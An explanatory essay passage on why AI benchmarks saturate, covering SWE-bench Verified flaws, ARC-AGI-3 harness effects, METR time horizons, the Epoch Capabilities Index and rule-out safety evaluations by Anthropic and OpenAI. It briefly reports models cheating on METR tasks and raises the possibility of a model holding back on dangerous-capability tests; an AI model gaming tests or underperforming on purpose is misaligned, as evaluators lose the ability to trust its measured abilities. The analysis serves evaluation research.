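SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs, also had a real ceiling well below 100%. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 items, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 items, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score about 84%, and anyone who took 100% as the maximum would conclude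 that it still had a sixth of the test to master.

Leaked questions raise scores, and can raise them past the real ceiling. Suppose a faulty test accepts only the exact repair that a project's programmers made. A model that saw the repair during training can reproduce it and pass, while a model that finds a different correct solution fails. On such a benchmark, a score well above 84% could reflect memory rather than skill. The two errors don't reliably cancel out, because flawed tests affect every model while leaks help only the models that saw the answers.

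FrontierMath offers a rough check on whether access to a benchmark's problems inflates scores. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. Epoch AI withholds the other 20. If access had helped, OpenAI's models should have done better on the 28. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of them and 55% of the withheld 20, and that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% and 50%. Epoch AI did not consider the difference for GPT-5.4 Pro statistically significant, and the 28 may be harder or have contained more faulty problems. Still, these results show no sign that OpenAI's access inflated its scores.

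### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of test conditions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and people can solve all of the games. The score also depends on how many actions a system needs. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, according to the April revision of the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

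On the day it published that last score, the foundation also published a score of 99.9% for the same model. The two runs used different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so the model can reuse earlier work.

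| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness raised Astra's best score by 37 points, from 62.7% to 99.9%, which is more than the 32.5 points by which Astra beat Opus 5 on the Standard harness. Extra spending can't explain the gain, since the higher-scoring run cost about $19,000 and the lower-scoring one about $26,000. At low effort, the harness made a difference of 80 points.

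Earlier models probably had the same handicap. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining reasoning and condensing histories had tripled the company's scores. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support its explanation. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the software project Strands Agents, reports that score for Opus 5 with the project's own harness. Nobody independent seems to have checked the figure. If it is right, Opus 5 could already finish every game when its official score was 30%.

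Which score to use depends on the purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models like for like, and a forecaster tracking a trend also needs to keep the harness the same. An evaluator who wants an upper bound on what a model can do should use the higher score, because the model's users can have the same features. Comparing a new model's higher score with an older model's Standard score exaggerates progress. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model tested on the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own launch coverage made this comparison.

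ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more actions than people even after they could solve the games. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra instead needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The score is capped at 100%, so it can show little of this lead, but action counts could still distinguish between later systems.

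### Does expert judgment limit the supply of tests?

If benchmarks wear out this fast, someone has to keep replacing them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that this will become harder as models improve, because few people can write valid items at the frontier. They define a benchmark's validity, B, as a sum over its items:

B = Σ ω φ(θ − c)(1 − z).

Here c is the ability of the leading models, θ is an item's difficulty, ω is its weight, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far leaks or targeted training have spoiled it. The function φ, like the item information P(1 − P), is largest when difficulty matches ability, so test makers need harder items to restore B as c rises. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of an item rises ever more steeply with its difficulty. They add that test makers will invest too little in tests because they receive only part of the benefit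 the tests bring to everyone else.

The argument about validity is sound, but the one about costs rests on weaker evidence. Esposito and Zhang use pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a platform that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation work. These professionals earned more per hour than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This suggests that the relevant skills are scarce, but it doesn't show that costs accelerate as models improve, because the data don't track the price of a new benchmark item over time. A premium of that size would also hardly make a benchmark unaffordable. In addition, micro1 has a commercial interest in the idea that expert judgment is scarce.

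FrontierMath gives the argument some support. Professional mathematicians had to write the Tier 4 problems, more than a third of the problems turned out to be faulty, and the tier lasted about 14 months. Even experts evidently found it hard to write difficult problems correctly.

But the shortage may apply mainly to one kind of test. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual recipe as text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in several hours. It calls this recipe obsolete and suggests relaxing at least one of these requirements. Test makers can use unsolved problems, such as the 68 open conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), of which Astra resolved 3%. They can also use longer tasks, although Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* already describes METR's time-horizon measure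 as saturated. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses the possibility of using AI to do some of the work of making tests, and the AI-assisted review of FrontierMath is an example.

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest example of a test that was hard for AI systems without being hard for human experts. ARC Prize tried its games on about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and the best AI system still started at 0.5%. Yet ARC-AGI-3 lost most of its headroom in six months, less than half the time FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted. More experts might have produced better problems for FrontierMath, but a shortage of experts can't explain why a test of ordinary human abilities lost its headroom even faster.

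## Long-running scales: time horizons and capability indexes

Researchers have tried to build scales that outlast any single benchmark. METR's time horizon rates a model by the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks of differing difficulty into one score. Both scales cover models from several years, which no single benchmark in the record has done while leaving room to measure further improvement. But both still need people to supply tasks that the newest models fail.

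### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using 170 tasks, most of them in software. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies thirtyfold takes about eight hours.

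METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. Kwa and colleagues used over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by professionals with an average of about five years of experience. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a program scores the results.

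METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log[ P / (1 − P) ] = α − β log₂ t.

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, α is higher for stronger models, and β says how fast the odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At P = 50% the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is

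t₅₀ = 2^(α/β).

METR's method is item response theory, except that it measures an item's difficulty by how long the item takes a human instead of estimating it from test results. This gives the scale a unit people understand and lets METR compare models that have no useful test in common. GPT-2 had a time horizon of about two seconds, and GPT-5 had one of about three hours.

In a January note on the limits of the method, one of the paper's main authors explained for METR (2026) that a model's time horizon is the amount of serial human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate. A three-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work unattended for three hours, and the model is usually much faster than a human at the same work.

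Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. With a larger set of tasks, METR later estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

### Why the upper limit runs away

To locate the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model mostly solves and some that it mostly fails. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the range of tasks METR has. The estimate is then extrapolated, and small changes in the curve's slope change it a lot.

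Take a model that succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks, and suppose the only longer tasks are five that each take 16 hours. A curve drawn through those two success rates gives these horizons:

| 16-hour tasks solved, out of five | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 2 | 10 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 3 | 30 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 4 | about 1,800 hours | 16 hours |
| 5 | no upper limit | no upper limit |

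Solving two tasks instead of three cuts the 50% horizon to a third, while solving four multiplies it by about 60. METR's real fits are steadier because they use tasks of many lengths, but they have the same asymmetry. The tasks a model solves constrain the lower limit on its horizon, and only failures can constrain the upper limit.

The problem became clear when METR evaluated Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit is about 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is about 2.4 times the lower limit. If horizons double every four months, the interval covers about 15 months of progress. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the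 estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

METR had enlarged its suite only the month before, in January, when it released Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). The new suite has 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 tasks of eight hours or longer instead of 14. For Claude Opus 4.5, one of the leading models of late 2025, this lowered the upper confidence limit from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. Longer tasks evidently help, but the gain lasted one generation of models. METR already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

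METR was already building longer tasks before the release of Opus 4.6 because leading models could complete many of the existing ones, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Making longer tasks is difficult partly because of the cost. Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and a programmer with a job could hardly take it on. In the January suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

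### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's estimates for some leading models show how quickly the measure ran out of room:

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | at least 16 hours |

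METR reported Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon only as "at least 16 hours." Just 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite are 16 hours or longer, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A lower bound is the correct way to report a score near a ceiling, but it makes the model hard to place on a trend, because true horizons of 17 hours and 170 hours would both satisfy it.

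When METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. The highest estimate is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR did not consider the figures robust.

None of the obvious ways to score cheating is right. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which nobody has tested. A model probably cheats more often on tasks it finds hard, so dropping the runs would remove failures and push the horizon up. The choice matters far more near the ceiling, because a handful of runs on long tasks determines the upper part of the curve.

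The 16-hour limit also affects the trend line. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents and the software business, follows METR's rule of leaving models out of the fit when their 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours. The rule keeps bad measurements from distorting the line, but it also excludes the most capable models, so a sharp rise above the trend can't steepen the line until someone builds longer tasks. A forecaster who extends the line therefore relies on a fixed rule that discards the observations most likely to show the line is wrong.

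In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that the suite looks exhausted only because METR uses a 50% success threshold, and that it still has plenty of headroom at 80% or 95%. The table of 16-hour tasks partly supports him. Solving four of the tasks instead of two raises the 80% horizon from 2.4 to 16 hours, but the 50% horizon from 10 to about 1,800. The 80% horizon falls among shorter tasks, which METR has more of. In the original paper, it was about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon. Still, a stricter threshold adds no new failures to the data, and at 95% a single faulty task in twenty could decide the result. Anyone who needs an upper bound on what a model might do also cares about the tasks it completes half the time.

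The suite may have understated Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member points out that the model solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. This does not necessarily imply a horizon above 12 hours, because solving a task once in several attempts is a much lower bar than solving it half the time. A model with a 30% chance per attempt has an 88% chance of at least one success in six. The staff member also notes that AI agents have built, imperfectly, a web browser and a C compiler, which would have taken people weeks or months. This is consistent with a horizon well above 12 hours on unusually well-specified work, as is METR's own upper limit of 66 hours.

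### How much the modelling choices matter

In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) discussed a mistake it had just fixed in its regularization, a penalty that keeps the values in a fitted formula from becoming extreme. The fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

The difference between old and new models makes sense because a penalty on the slope tends to flatten the curve. For a newer model, whose 50% crossing lies beyond most of the tasks, a flatter curve moves the crossing later. An older model's crossing moves less because there are tasks on both sides of it. Becker remembered METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours. The current figure of 12 hours is 17% lower, which is consistent with the correction.

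So the mistake made recent models look too strong. It was also small. At four months per doubling, 20% equals a bit more than one month of progress, while the interval for Opus 4.6 covers 15 months.

The logistic curve can fit badly. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon METR put at 59 minutes although the model solved about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. Its failure on every task lasting two to four hours pulled the whole curve down. Most 2025 models had horizons between one and four hours, and according to *How to game the METR plot*, METR's data had only 14 samples in that range. A few unsuitable tasks could therefore lower a leading model's estimate, and a few lucky successes could raise it.

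Nguyen and Fithian relaxed the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve that can only rise. Difficulty rose close to linearly over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the refit moved some of those horizons outside METR's 95% intervals.

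The flat stretch in Nguyen and Fithian's curve matters for judging whether progress has sped up. Leading models crossed it between GPT-4, with a horizon of 4 minutes, and o1, with a horizon of 40, so some of the growth in horizons over those 21 months required little increase in the difficulty of the tasks models could complete. Since then, every doubling has required a real increase in difficulty, yet horizons have doubled at least as fast. If the curve is right, METR's plot understates how much faster recent models have improved than those of 2023 and 2024. But the curve is based on the same small number of long tasks, so it can't show whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate past 16 hours.

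Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated attempts add less information than expected. When the same AI system tried the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent. Extra runs on the existing long tasks are cheap, but they are a poor replacement for new tasks.

Some critics think the uncertainty is too large for the chart to be useful. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a clearly better model released 15 months later, overlap substantially. This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models attempted the same tasks. If the suite happens to contain some unusually easy ones, both estimates will be too high, so the difference between the models can be much more certain than either one's horizon. The objection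 is stronger for the newest models, because hardly any existing tasks would separate them.

### The update of November 2026

METR published results on longer tasks on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. The new suite, TH2, contains tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, as well as more open-ended work. Some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*.

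The reported doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That falls between METR's two estimates from the January suite, which were 89 days for the trend since 2024 and 131 days for the trend since 2023. If the January suite had missed a large acceleration, longer tasks should have produced a much shorter doubling time. So the January suite seems to have given imprecise estimates for the best models without getting the trend badly wrong.

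This leaves two kinds of error possible. The old suite could have overestimated or underestimated every model's horizon by the same factor without changing the doubling time. Its estimate for any single model near the ceiling could also have been far too high or too low. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours", was a lower bound, so a higher result on longer tasks would not contradict it.

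The new suite's harder tasks raise the ceiling, but METR has the least evidence about how long these tasks take people. Timing several people on tasks that take weeks is rarely practical, so the lengths of such tasks have to rest largely on estimates. A uniform error in task lengths would not change the doubling time, but an error confined to the longest tasks would. If experts overestimated the length of every task above 16 hours by a factor of two, models with horizons in that range would gain an extra doubling, or 3.6 months of apparent progress, while older models' horizons would stay the same.

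### Witkin's criticism of the METR graph

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the human times were never good enough, even for short tasks, and that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI systems will soon replace knowledge workers. His three main complaints are about the tasks, leaked answers and the people METR timed.

Witkin points out that the tasks are unrealistic. A program can score all of them, few penalize a single mistake, and none requires working with others. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged these limitations and rated the tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks the chart showing this should have been the headline result.

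He also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. About 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied 97 of the original 170 tasks, have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's suite. Of those, eleven consist of tasks with public solutions, and ten more consist of tasks that are themselves public.

Witkin's most serious complaint is about how long humans were recorded as taking on the tasks. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks, and he calculates that it had about three successful attempts per task. It also paid people by the hour, so slower people earned more. If they dawdled, the tasks would look longer and the models stronger than they are.

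METR's bonuses weaken this last point. Witkin himself reports that whoever completed a task fastest received a bonus of the full hourly rate times the average time spent on it. On a task averaging four hours, working an hour longer earns one extra hour's pay but may forfeit a bonus worth four hours' pay. Someone who doesn't expect to finish first still has an incentive to work slowly, but the bonus also creates an incentive to work quickly.

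METR researchers respond to such criticism by claiming less for the time horizon than many of their readers do. METR's January note concedes that people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't support, though its author still believes in the core results. Kwa and colleagues had already tested whether the trend depends on tidy tasks. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the task set, with no sign of a plateau. The 30% figure describes models released up to early 2025, so it is a poor guide to what later models can do.

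A model's time horizon depends heavily on whose completion times are used to measure it. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same issues in METR's own software as its maintainers, who already knew the code. A model's horizon on such work could therefore be several hours by the contractors' times and well under an hour by the maintainers'. Both estimates are valid, but an employer who wants to know whether a model can replace a long-serving programmer needs the shorter one.

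*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how much the weakness of the human data affects the results. This later reanalysis is a post by a pseudonymous writer who had AI write nearly all the code. Accounting for the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. If all the times were off by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

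One of those variations counted failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages. In the original paper, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Leaving out the failures makes hard tasks look shorter, because the average excludes people who would have needed much longer. Including them raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. Leaving them out therefore makes AI systems look weaker, whereas Witkin fears that paying people by the hour makes AI systems look stronger.

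Witkin is right about the level. A 12-hour horizon could easily be 5 or 28 hours with a different but reasonable set of human times, even before allowing for the shortage of long tasks. But he goes too far when he says that it is hard to find anything of substance in the chart, because most of the problems he raises would shift all models' horizons together and leave the growth rate unchanged. Leaked answers are an exception, since newer models may have seen more of them. ErnestScribbler raises another possible exception, which METR's public data isn't enough to settle. If stronger programmers tended to take the harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

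### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links tests

As Nguyen and Fithian explain, the Epoch Capabilities Index also builds on item response theory but doesn't tie ability to how long tasks take humans or to any other outside measure. This lets it combine many benchmarks, but it also leaves its points without an everyday meaning. The only way to find out what a model with 150 points can do that one with 142 can't is to look up their results.

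The index treats each benchmark roughly as the two-parameter formula of item response theory treats an item. It uses a model's expected score in place of the chance of a correct answer, and gives each benchmark its own difficulty and discrimination value *a*. A program fits the abilities, difficulties and discrimination values together to reproduce all the known scores as closely as possible.

The index links benchmarks through models that were tested on more than one. Suppose two benchmarks both have *a* = 1, and the older one's difficulty is set at 0. An early model scores 73% on the older benchmark, which implies an ability of 1. A later model scores 95% on it, which implies an ability of 3, and 27% on the newer benchmark. A score of 27% implies an ability one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, so the newer benchmark's difficulty is 4. A third model is tested only on the newer benchmark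 and scores 88%, so its ability is 6. The index therefore places the third model five units above the early one, even though they were never tested on the same benchmark.

On the older benchmark alone, the latest model would have scored 99.8%. Scores rising from 73% to 95% to 99.8% would have made progress seem to be running out, even though the second gain in capability was larger than the first. Linking the benchmarks removes this distortion without requiring old models to be rerun on new tests.

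Epoch AI has used its index to track the best models for much longer than most benchmarks stay useful. The top score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch found that growth nearly doubled after April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year. A later analysis, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 to Astra, the top score rose by about 16 points a year. Growth has therefore stayed close to its faster rate rather than speeding up again.

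METR's time horizons show a similar change. In the January data, they doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 89 days since 2024. Because the two scales are built so differently, together they are better evidence than one alone. They are not independent, though, because they rate many of the same models, and reasoning models particularly improved scores on mathematics and programming, which count toward both scales.

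The scales have agreed less well about individual models. Marcus, citing a chart by the writer Ramez Naam, notes that Claude Mythos Preview was close to the trend on Epoch's index, although it had passed the reliable range of METR's time-horizon scale. He takes this as a sign that the jump was confined to software. He may be right, since averaging over many subjects dilutes a leap in one. But saturated benchmarks in the index would also hold down a very strong model's score, and the comparison doesn't show which explanation is correct. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, describes a METR study inside Anthropic which estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

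### When every linked test is near its ceiling

Linking moves the ceiling from the easiest benchmark to the hardest but can't remove it. If a fourth model in the two-benchmark example scored 99% on the newer test, its estimated ability would be 8.6. At 99.5% the estimate would be 9.3, and at 100% it would have no upper limit. Ten more benchmarks of the same difficulty would narrow the range of plausible abilities somewhat, but as with a single test, one benchmark on which the model still fails half the items would narrow it much more.

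Wrong answer keys do more damage here than on an ordinary leaderboard. If 5% of the newer benchmark's items are faulty and no model can pass them, even a perfect model scores 95% and receives an ability of about 6.9, so the scale can't measure ability above that level. Faults can also distort scores below the ceiling. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on the original FrontierMath Tier 4 could have been as much as 60% of the sound problems, a difference that equals 0.9 units of ability in this formula. A statistician can adjust for a ceiling below 100%, but only if someone has found the faults.

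The links between benchmarks become less precise as the benchmarks saturate. The newer benchmark was placed on the scale using a model that scored 95% on the older one. If that score could have been anything from 93% to 97%, the model's ability could be anywhere from 2.6 to 3.5. The estimated difficulty of the newer benchmark shifts with it, and so does the estimated ability of every model tested only on that benchmark. Test makers often release a hard benchmark when the leading models are close to the maximum score on the previous one, which is when those models' scores link the two least precisely. They could avoid this by also testing some weaker models on the new benchmark, as long as it has enough easy items for those models to score above zero.

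Time horizons are less vulnerable to weak links, because human completion time places a new task on the scale without results from earlier models. But METR can seldom measure human times for the longest tasks. The Epoch index can include a benchmark that nobody has timed, such as a set of research problems that no person has solved, but only once some model has begun to solve it. Until then, model results give only a lower bound on the benchmark's difficulty.

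## Safety assessments: checklists, thresholds and tests that were passed in full

Developers rely on rule-out evaluations to justify releasing models without stronger safeguards, but the reasoning behind these tests works only while models fail them.

### The rule-out argument

Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. Any model with the dangerous ability could pass the test.
2. If this model could pass the test, it would have done so under the evaluators' conditions.
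3. This model failed.

Evaluators can conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability if it failed the test, the test covers every route to the harm, and the model performed as well as it could. They can observe the failure directly, but they have to argue for the other two premises. A test may miss a route to the harm. For example, a test that asks a model to carry out a whole cyberattack by itself can't rule out that the model would make a mediocre hacker much more effective. A model that could have passed may also fail because evaluators didn't draw out its full ability or because it was holding back.

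When a model passes, the argument supports no conclusion at all. The pass doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because models without the dangerous ability may pass the same test. Suppose evaluators believe beforehand that there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability. How far the result should move them depends on how often models with and without it would pass:

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a failure | Chance of danger after a pass |
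|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well chosen | 95% | 10% | 1% | 70% |
| Weak elicitation | 50% | 5% | 12% | 71% |
| Too easy | 99% | 90% | 2% | 22% |

Passing the test that is too easy raises the risk estimate only from 20% to 22%. A failure would still be reassuring, but the leading models no longer fail. Weak elicitation is harder to notice, so evaluators who believe they used a well-chosen test properly will put the remaining risk at 1% when it is 12%.

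When a model passes a test for a dangerous ability in full, its developer can write a harder test, look for other kinds of evidence, or act as though the model has the ability, as a precaution. In February 2026, Anthropic looked for other evidence, and OpenAI took the precautionary approach.

### Deciding when to test

Developers also have to decide how often to repeat their tests, since a model changes during development. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required the company to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms.

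The policy also included a sixfold safety buffer. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the tests should give a warning at 100. If evaluators last tested at 99 units and saw no warning, they would test again by 396, well before the danger point.

This margin depends on an accurate estimate of effective compute, which is based on how earlier models' performance grew with scale. Suppose a new training method improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, but the improvement is estimated as only a threefold increase. The model would pass the danger point without triggering a test. The three-month rule was a backup for catching such improvements, which can come from fine-tuning or better tools.

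Anthropic lengthened the backstop to six months in 2024, using calendar time because it had no better measure of how much such improvements added. But AI systems now progress more in six months. Time horizons grow 1.8-fold in that period at METR's first estimated doubling time of seven months, and 3.2-fold at the latest estimate of 3.6 months.

The third version of the policy, in force since February 2026, replaced these triggers with regular risk reports, in which Anthropic argues for its view of the overall risk from its models. It also introduced roadmaps of planned safety work. A risk report can include evidence that a compute trigger would miss, but it depends much more on the company's judgement.

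### Claude Opus 4.6: full marks and a survey of 16 people

Anthropic's policies grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The fourth, ASL-4, required stronger safeguards than the company's models then had. The threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had used a set of tests to rule this out for earlier models.

Claude Opus 4.6 reached the maximum score on those tests, so they could not set an upper bound on its abilities. Anthropic then asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job, and they said no. Anthropic based its decision not to apply ASL-4 on their answers. METR's time horizon estimate for the model did not provide an upper bound either, because its confidence interval extended far above the estimate.

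People who work with a model every day can notice weaknesses that a benchmark doesn't cover, such as losing track of a project's purpose. But even a unanimous sample of 16 is statistically compatible with 17% of a much larger staff disagreeing. A shared error is probably a bigger worry, since the respondents all worked for the same company, which had a commercial interest in the answer.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the staff survey results it cited provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and noted that earlier research had found it difficult to get calibrated answers to such surveys. An updated version of the review adds that Anthropic had relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites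 and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had received answers to more than two dozen questions about the report, which gave it a much better basis for judgement than the public had.

Staff surveys can err in either direction. In one Anthropic system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks, all the AI research tests were close to saturation, and heavy users reported a median productivity gain of two times and a mean of over three. wunan, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suspected that these productivity figures were inflated. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also doubts a later fourfold figure, calling it very unlikely that AI was as useful to the company as having its technical staff do everything four times faster. If staff tend to overrate AI's help, their judgement that it can't replace a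 colleague is more credible, although the two questions are different.

The tests had become uninformative about Opus 4.6, but they did not necessarily underestimate it. Nobody has shown that the model could do the job, and the 16 researchers were probably right. Nine months later, Anthropic still thought Claude Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its whole research staff, although that is a higher standard.

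METR's more important objection was that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI research would accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. The test used in the rule-out argument may therefore have measured the wrong ability. A model that can't replace any researcher may still help all of them work faster, which can bring more dangerous models sooner.

### Cyberattacks: trends that fell behind and ratings made in doubt

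In cybersecurity, assuming a fixed doubling time clearly underestimated AI progress. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) first estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubled every 8 months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. It later found two models above both trends.

Revising the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 raised the implied increase over one year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. If the shorter doubling time was correct, anyone who used the old one for a year would have underestimated the length of task by half. The next models exceeded even the revised rate, but two models aren't enough to show whether cyber ability had jumped once or had begun to grow faster still.

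AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and rated it the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The model could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours.

OpenAI had already begun to assign risk levels to models without proof that they had reached them. Its Preparedness Framework rates a model's cyber ability as "High" if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, and "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High as a precaution. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. On 1 September it classified Astra as its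 first Critical model.

Under a precautionary rating, a developer that cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold treats the threshold as crossed until a test shows otherwise. This reverses the usual presumption. OpenAI did this at the High level instead of taking the missing evidence as reassurance.

Rating a model higher as a precaution can overstate its abilities and lead to unnecessary restrictions. It also makes ratings harder to interpret, because "High" may mean that a model has shown the ability or only that nobody can rule it out. OpenAI settled on the higher rating for Astra after 25 days of doubt, so the August warning does not look overcautious.

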